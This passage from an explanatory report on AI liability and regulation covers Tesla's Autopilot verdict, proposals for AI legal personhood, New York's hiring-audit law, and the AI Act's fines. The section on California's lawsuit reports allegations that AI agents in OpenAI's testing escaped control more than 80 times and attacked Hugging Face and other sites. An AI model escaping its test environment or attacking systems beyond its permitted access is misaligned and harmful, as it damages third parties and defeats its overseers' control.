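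The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had argued that the proposal overlapped with the AI Act and the new product directive. It did overlap on injuries from products, but only slightly on decisions about benefits, hiring and credit, where the harm is usually financial. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

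### Dividing the bill between manufacturer and operator

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a jury can divide responsibility. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) summarises the case. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot system on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

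Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver was supposed to watch the road. Tesla blamed McGee, who had also pressed the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold the system and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

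Tesla appealed, and the case was still before the appeals court in July 2026. That month, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, or about $129 million. They argued that Florida law sets this limit and that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. The innovation argument is weaker if driver assistance was unsafe on that road, because liability is partly meant to discourage unsafe use.

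A robotaxi has no driver to take most of the blame for a crash. For other systems, the law has to divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the operator. Three common tests are who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost (control), who had the information to foresee it, and who can best insure against it. The control test often gives a clear answer once the cause of the harm is known.

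| Cause of the harm | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The housing program counts corrected payslips twice | The vendor |
| The city lowers the 10% line to save money | The city |
| A robotaxi operator skips the cleaning of its sensors | The operator |
| A business lets an agent delete files without approval, against the instructions | The business |
| A new version of the underlying model ignores the agent's limits | The model's developer |

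People who want manufacturers to pay for most harm point out that only the manufacturer can repair every copy of a system, and that it can spread the cost over all its customers. Others object that operators who never pay will take less care. For example, a business would have less reason to keep a setting that requires approval for deletions switched on, and the manufacturer cannot check the business's settings every day.

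The European Parliament proposed the opposite emphasis in 2020. Its proposal would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and required them to buy insurance, with liability capped at €2 million for death or injury. Victims can usually find the operator, which also decides where and how to use the system. But a small charity that runs a purchased program cannot inspect it, and may have little hope of recovering money from a large vendor. Gardhouse and colleagues call this fragmentation of responsibility the "many-hands problem", and doubt that requiring manufacturers to disclose information is enough to solve it for agents.

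The law can also protect the victim first and divide the cost later. Suppose a court finds the vendor 70% and the city 30% responsible for a loss of €100,000, and the vendor is bankrupt. If each pays only its own share, the victim gets €30,000. Under joint liability, the city pays the full €100,000, including the €70,000 it cannot recover from the vendor. That is hard on the city, but the city could have checked that the vendor was insured, which the victim could not have done. The Product Liability Directive uses joint liability when several companies are liable for the same damage. The fairest arrangement seems to be joint liability to the victim, after which the liable parties divide the cost according to how much control each had.

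### Making the AI itself liable

Some proposals would make the AI system itself liable. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

Companies are already legal persons although they have no bodies or feelings, and in maritime law people can bring a claim against a ship. If a robot were also a legal person, its own fund or insurance policy could pay victims even when nobody could show which of several firms was at fault. More recently, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued that advanced AI systems with goals of their own should be able to own property and make contracts, because they would then have something to lose by turning against people.

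More than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics opposed the Parliament's idea in an open letter in 2018. The main practical objection is the judgment-proof problem. If a company gives its agent €100,000 and the agent causes €1 million of damage, the victims get a tenth of their losses, while the company keeps money it might otherwise have owed them. A law could require a larger fund or insurance, but it could impose the same requirement on the company without making the agent a person.

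It is also doubtful that fining an AI agent would deter it from causing harm. A fine changes a company's behaviour because its managers and shareholders want to keep their money. Nobody has shown that taking money from a current agent would make it, or its later versions, more careful.

Identifying the defendant would also be hard. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were probably copies of a few models. A court would have to decide whether the defendant is each copy, each model or the whole group, and a copy can disappear when its task ends.

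The Commission never proposed such a status, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule it out. Salib and Goldstein's argument could become more relevant if AI systems start to pursue lasting goals of their own, but insurance is a better way to compensate victims.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Since the state's AI law probably did not even require OpenAI to report the attack, he relied on older and more general laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and has two legal grounds:

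- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.
- **Public nuisance.** This covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state alleges that unsafe tests endanger any computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from them.

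California argues in its complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, removed protections from them during tests and used a flawed test environment. The state also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with published material and redacted messages.

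The state wants court orders that would stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also seeks restitution of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control, the two defendants would owe $400,000. If it counted one misleading assurance to each of a million customers, they would owe $5 billion. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court orders could matter more than a penalty near $400,000.

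OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Other companies do face a similar suit, though not from the state. Four days earlier, four nonprofit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). That other labs have the same problem does not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

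OpenAI may have a better defence against the public nuisance claim, because it could argue that Hugging Face's servers are private property and that a break-in does not interfere with a right the whole public shares. American courts disagree about how far public nuisance claims can go. In 2017 a California appeals court accepted one against paint manufacturers over lead in old houses, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer. The state's argument may be stronger if it can prove the wider pattern it alleges, which includes attacks on public information websites and a foreign government's health database.

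Neither ground would require OpenAI to compensate Hugging Face for its costs, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim. Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, filed in June 2026, is closer to ordinary liability law. It includes claims for negligence and strict liability, seeks damages, and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

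### Assessments as evidence in court

A company's own safety documents can become evidence against it. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI did not do the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks. If the state proves this, the framework would show that OpenAI knew monitoring was important and promised the public more monitoring than it did.

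An impact assessment can also help or harm its author. Suppose the city's assessment predicts that the hardship fund described earlier would prevent €80,000 of damage a year. If the fund costs €60,000 a year and the city rejects it without giving a reason, the assessment provides most of the evidence for a negligence case, because it shows that the city knew about the harm and declined a remedy that cost less than the damage. The assessment would support the city's defence if the fund cost €100,000 a year and the city chose another safeguard instead.

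American courts have long used internal studies in this way. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto fire. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was dangerous, and the company could have fixed it cheaply.

A company that assesses its system well can still lose in court. A court can find that a reasonable company would have tested more, even if the whole industry tests equally little. Under strict liability, care is no defence, but the assessment still matters. A manufacturer that listed a fault among its known risks can hardly argue that nobody could have discovered it, as the development-risk defence requires. Under the Product Liability Directive, a claimant can also ask for the assessment and compare it with what the company did.

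Companies may respond by writing less down. Their lawyers may advise them to describe risks vaguely, discuss them only by phone, or have the study done through a law firm so they can claim it is confidential. An assessment written mainly for a future trial is of little use to engineers who need to know what could go wrong.

One solution would be to keep assessments out of court. Similarly, in American federal courts, a victim generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. That rule exists so that companies are not afraid to fix things. But unlike those repairs, an assessment is made before the harm, and it is often the best evidence victims have of what the company knew at that point.

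It seems better to admit assessments as evidence and make companies that didn't study a risk at least as liable as those that did. A court can treat the failure to study an obvious risk as negligence in itself. If the law required the study, skipping it is also a breach, and the directive may let the court presume a defect if the requirement was meant to prevent that kind of harm. A company then gains little by not looking, and is safest if it finds the risk, records its response and can show that the safeguard was in use on the day of the accident.

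## Checking compliance and enforcing the duties

A court usually examines an assessment only after someone has been harmed and sued. An authority can check earlier, while the system is running, whether the assessment exists and is accurate. A binding duty changes what companies and agencies do only if someone checks, and few authorities have done this well so far.

The work consists of five tasks. Suppose an authority supervises the cities that use housing-benefit programs.

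1. It finds out whom the duty covers. It needs a list of all the cities with such a program, including those that believe theirs is exempt.
2. It obtains the documents, such as the impact assessment, the test results and the contract with the vendor.
3. It tests the documents against the system. It reruns a sample of claims, and watches whether caseworkers really review the refusals.
4. It orders a remedy, such as reopening wrongly refused claims, and returns later to see whether the city carried it out.
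5. It penalises breaches heavily enough that ignoring the duty costs more than complying.

A failure at the first task undermines all the others, because an authority can't ask for documents from a city it doesn't know about.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 has had more outside scrutiny than most AI laws. When it took effect in July 2023, the city became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, must have an independent auditor audit the tool for bias every year. The employer must post the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The audit reports impact ratios (each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's) by sex and race. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post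 a very low one and still comply, though other discrimination laws apply.

Five months after the start, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%), according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives smaller counts for the same project (14 reports and 12 notices from 267 employers) but similar percentages. A longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), had found only 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although more than 98% use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening, according to an industry report.

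#### Why a missing audit proves nothing

These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors, including a person's judgement. Suppose two shops buy the same program for scoring CVs. One interviews whoever scores highest. The other gives the score a weight of 30%, and the interview and references 35% each. Only the first shop needs an audit, although both use the same software and the second chose its own weights. Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, calls this a loophole because an employer can properly say that the law does not cover it if human managers play the predominant part in the decision.

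Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the law required one. They list seven possible explanations. The employer may have no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have had an audit done and kept the result private, sent its notices by email or post, or put the documents where hardly anyone would find them. Not all of these are breaches, and only an authority with access to the employer's records could tell them apart.

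The published results are also probably skewed towards favorable ones. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, the traditional warning line. The tools could be fair, but Consumer Reports mentions forthcoming research suggesting that many hiring tools fall below that line. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers withhold bad results because publishing them could invite discrimination lawsuits. Lawyers may therefore advise employers that breaking Local Law 144 is safer than publishing bad results.

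The penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasts a year costs at most $547,500. Suppose an audit costs $20,000. An employer that cares only about money will pay for it if the chance of the maximum fine is above 3.7% (20,000 ÷ 547,500). If a bad result would also bring $200,000 in expected legal costs, the chance has to be above 40%. The law does not specify whether a violation means a tool, an applicant or a job advertisement, so the real maximum could be much higher, but the deterrent would still depend on the chance of getting caught.

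### What the city found and what its auditors found

That chance was small. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had received only two complaints about hiring tools in those two years (Hoodline, 2026).

The auditors tested the complaint system by calling the city's hotline, and 75% of their test calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer in question. (Their firm, DCI, sells bias audits, so it benefits from stricter enforcement.) Even a perfect hotline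 would have helped only applicants who knew that a tool had rejected them and that the law covered it.

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors then reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

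The 17 are potential violations that nobody has fully investigated, and one company may account for several. On the other hand, all 32 companies had already published an audit, so the comparison covers only employers that had made some effort. Neither review shows how many of the employers that published no audit should have done so.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to track complaints properly, use technical experts and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found. It cited limited resources and a lack of evidence that non-compliance was widespread. The second reason is weak, because a department that waits for complaints and receives almost none would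 lack such evidence whether or not employers were complying.

Accounts differ on whether the department can investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues state that the law gives it no such power, while the Comptroller found that it may do so but rarely does. The review of the 32 companies shows that the department can at least read public websites unprompted.

#### Changes in 2026

The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, is now commissioner. The mayor has given the department more money and staff, and a new research division can handle investigations that depend on data. The commissioner can issue subpoenas. Levine's priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights, so the department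 has to divide its attention between hiring tools and other issues.

Legislators have responded too. A city bill from May 2026 would create an office to take complaints about algorithms through an online portal and recommend enforcement, according to Hoodline. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. State bills would close the loophole and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors.

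Connecticut's law, which applies from October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires notices to applicants instead of bias audits, as Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains. A court may consider an employer's voluntary testing in a discrimination case, which gives careful employers some reason to test. But without required audits, outsiders lose the public document they could use to check those employers.

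### Governments that check themselves

An authority inside government should find the first two tasks easier, because it already knows which departments exist and can order them to hand over documents. Canada's federal departments have had to publish algorithmic impact assessments since April 2019. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2025) reports that they had published 22 by August 2024, or about four a year, under a rule that binds about 97 institutions.

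As in New York, it is impossible to tell whether 22 is too few without knowing how many systems the rule covered. The government could find out from the public register of its AI systems, which it launched in November 2025 with about 400 entries. Many of these systems make no decisions about anyone, but an official could go through the list and record, for each system, either a link to its assessment or the reason it does not need one. The official should also record the date of each system's first real decision. Departments must publish assessments before production, so comparing that date with the publication date would show how many assessments came late.

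The published assessments have been useful. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, told Kaye that they are his main public source on the systems that affect his clients. One came with an additional analysis by gender and age, which departments rarely publish. He and other lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how a program sorted applicants.

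A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, gave US federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI. The term covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained staff, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that cannot provide them must stop using the system.

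An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a safeguard after finding, in writing, that it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report waivers to the White House budget office and publish a summary. An agency can therefore meet the deadline by adding the safeguards, switching the system off or waiving the requirement, but only the first two protect anyone. Anybody who counts compliant agencies should count the waivers separately and read the reasons for them. The officer who signs the waivers is a weak check because he or she works for the agency that wants the system. Agencies have also delayed before, with many getting extensions of up to a year under the previous administration's version of these rules.

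New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to a City & State (2026) article on another review by the state Comptroller. The city's technology office replied that its March report listed a record number of tools. That could mean that agencies now report more honestly or that they use more AI. An authority could find out which by comparing the list with the city's software purchases.

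### The AI Office's first requests

On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. On 24 August, it sent its first formal requests for information to the companies that make these models. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He considers their title, "Simple request for information", misleading.

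In its requests, the Office assumed that the companies had used the preceding year to prepare. It expected them to have checked whether their models fall under the rules and pose a systemic risk, drafted the technical documentation, and appointed a representative. They should also have signed the EU's code of practice or found another way to do what the code's three chapters require. The Office asked companies whose models pose a systemic risk further questions about Article 55, which requires them to test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build products on the models. These channels can bring in facts that the developer would prefer to leave out.

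According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

The number of incidents a company reports can depend on who asks. In its lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI admitted about three times as many losses of control to the attorney general's office as it had disclosed to the public. A formal request can therefore reveal more than a company volunteers, but the regulator still has to rely on the company's own account. Three civil society organisations made this point in an open letter to EU leaders. They want the EU to be able to verify what companies declare, for instance about computing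 power and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines if necessary.

#### Fines under the AI Act

The Act sets maximum fines by type of breach. For most companies the limit is the higher of the two figures.

| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of worldwide annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as social scoring | €35 million | 7% |
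| Main duties of manufacturers and operators of high-risk systems, and transparency duties | €15 million | 3% |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including failure to answer a request or a misleading answer | €15 million | 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to a national authority or assessment body | €7.5 million | 1% |

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for breaching its duties on a high-risk system. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower figure, so a vendor with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000.

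The table leaves two gaps for the housing program. Each EU country decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies, so a city may face no fine. Article 99, as adopted in 2024, also does not list the fundamental rights impact assessment among the duties that carry the 3% fine, so any penalty for skipping it depends on national law. That penalty could be among the lowest, even though the assessment is the duty that most directly protects claimants.

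The penalty in the last row is also low. A vendor that hides a breach from a national authority risks 1% on top of the 3% it would owe anyway. That is a weak deterrent if lying has a good chance of working.

### How far to trust an audit

Authorities with few experts rely on outside auditors, and the New York audits show several ways an audit can comply with the law but be uninformative.

Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and employers leave them out of the ratios. In an invented example, a tool selects 200 of 400 men (50%) and 168 of 400 women (42%), a ratio of 0.84. It also selects 80 of 200 people whose sex the employer does not know. If that group consists of 100 men, 60 of whom were selected, and 100 women, 20 of whom were selected, the true ratio is 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

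For tools that give scores, the law measures the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview half of all applicants. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, but the top 100 are 80 men and 20 women. The audit would report a ratio of 1 between the women's rate and the men's, while an employer that interviews only the top 100 would have a ratio of 0.25.

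Some audits used "test data" instead of records of real applicants, or pooled data in ways that a reader cannot follow. Other reports disappeared when employers and auditors replaced them with the new year's audit at the same web address, and one vanished from its website before the researchers had saved a copy.

#### Payment, standards and access

Local Law 144 bars the auditor from having a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide to peer review treats payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest. It recommends paying the reviewer's institution where possible and warns departments about reviewing each other's work, but each department still selects its own reviewer.

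The best evidence on how auditors are paid comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories then polluted less. Emissions are easier to measure than bias in an AI system, so the result may not fully apply to AI audits.

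AI auditors have no agreed method of measurement. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten bias tests to ten leading models. The tests all detected bias, but their rankings of the models were no more alike than chance would produce. The direction of the bias also varied. Models tended to favour women when forced to choose between candidates, but showed male stereotypes in freely written text. These were general models, not finished hiring tools, but a buyer who asks for "the least biased model" could get a different answer from each auditor. New York's rules specify the ratio to report. They leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

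Most employers rent their tools, so they and their auditors usually cannot see the vendor's training data or how the model works internally. The city also has no power over a vendor based elsewhere. Canada's guide calls for much more access, including to source code, audit trails and, where possible, the model itself.

An auditor who examines only the tool can also miss the steps around it. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes work on an outside assessment of a recruitment tool at a large public body. It diagrams the whole decision as a chain, in which each point is a piece of information and each arrow is a step where software or a person transforms it. The diagram covers both the manufacturer's system and the operator's use of it, so an assessor can see where actual use departs from the instructions.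 For the housing program, such a diagram would show whether anything happens between the program's refusal and the letter.

#### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is a public register. Gerchick and colleagues recommend keeping reports in a central repository, using a standard format and preserving old reports. At 44 reports in 16 months, a city could run a register with very little staff time. Without one, the six researchers needed hundreds of hours to find and process the reports.

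A yearly declaration would deal with null compliance. Each employer above a certain size would list its hiring tools and explain any exemption it claims. Failing to file would then be a breach, and a false statement would be punishable. If 10,000 employers each spent two hours on the declaration, they would spend 20,000 hours in total, and much of that time would fall on employers with nothing to report.

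Spot checks take the authority more work per case, but it doesn't have to check everyone. If a thorough check takes 40 hours, 30 checks a year take 1,200 hours, or about two-thirds of one full-time job. Outside review before release adds time to a project, and Canada's guide suggests that departments allow one to three months for it.

Assigning auditors at random would take away an employer's right to choose an auditor who knows its business, and fees would probably rise if auditors had to do more work. Access to vendors' models puts trade secrets at risk. A right to sue would make up for a passive authority, but it could make employers even more reluctant to publish a bad result unless withholding it carried at least as much risk.

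The declaration and the spot checks seem the best place to start, because New York's main problem is that most employers have published no audit and nobody knows how many should have. Better-paid auditors with better access would improve only the audits that employers commission.

### Signs that an assessment exists only on paper

None of these signs proves a breach. Each one justifies asking for the item in the last column.

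| Sign | Where it appeared | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation says the duty does not apply, and the exemption rests on its own description of how staff use the system | New York employers that give a tool's score slightly less weight than another criterion | Records of how often staff chose someone with a low score |
| All the published results are good | 96% of the impact ratios in early New York reports were above 0.8 | Every audit the organisation commissioned, including unpublished ones |
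| Many people are missing from the figures | New York audits without applicants' sex or race | A recalculation with unfavourable assumptions about the missing people |
| The measure does not match the decision | Scores compared at the median when employers interview far fewer people | Results at the cut-off the organisation really uses |
| The data do not come from the people affected | New York audits based on "test data" | Results for the organisation's own applicants or claimants |
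| Earlier versions have disappeared | New audits posted over old ones | Dated copies of every version |
| The auditor never had access to the system | Employers that rent tools from vendors | A list of what the auditor saw, ran and could not get |
| A reviewer found almost nothing wrong | One problem at 32 companies, where state auditors found at least 17 potential ones | A second review of the same files by someone else |
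| Nobody has complained | Two complaints in two years, and a hotline that misdirected three-quarters of test calls | A test complaint, followed to its end |
| The organisation excused itself from a safeguard | Waivers that US agencies can grant themselves | The written risk assessment behind the waiver |
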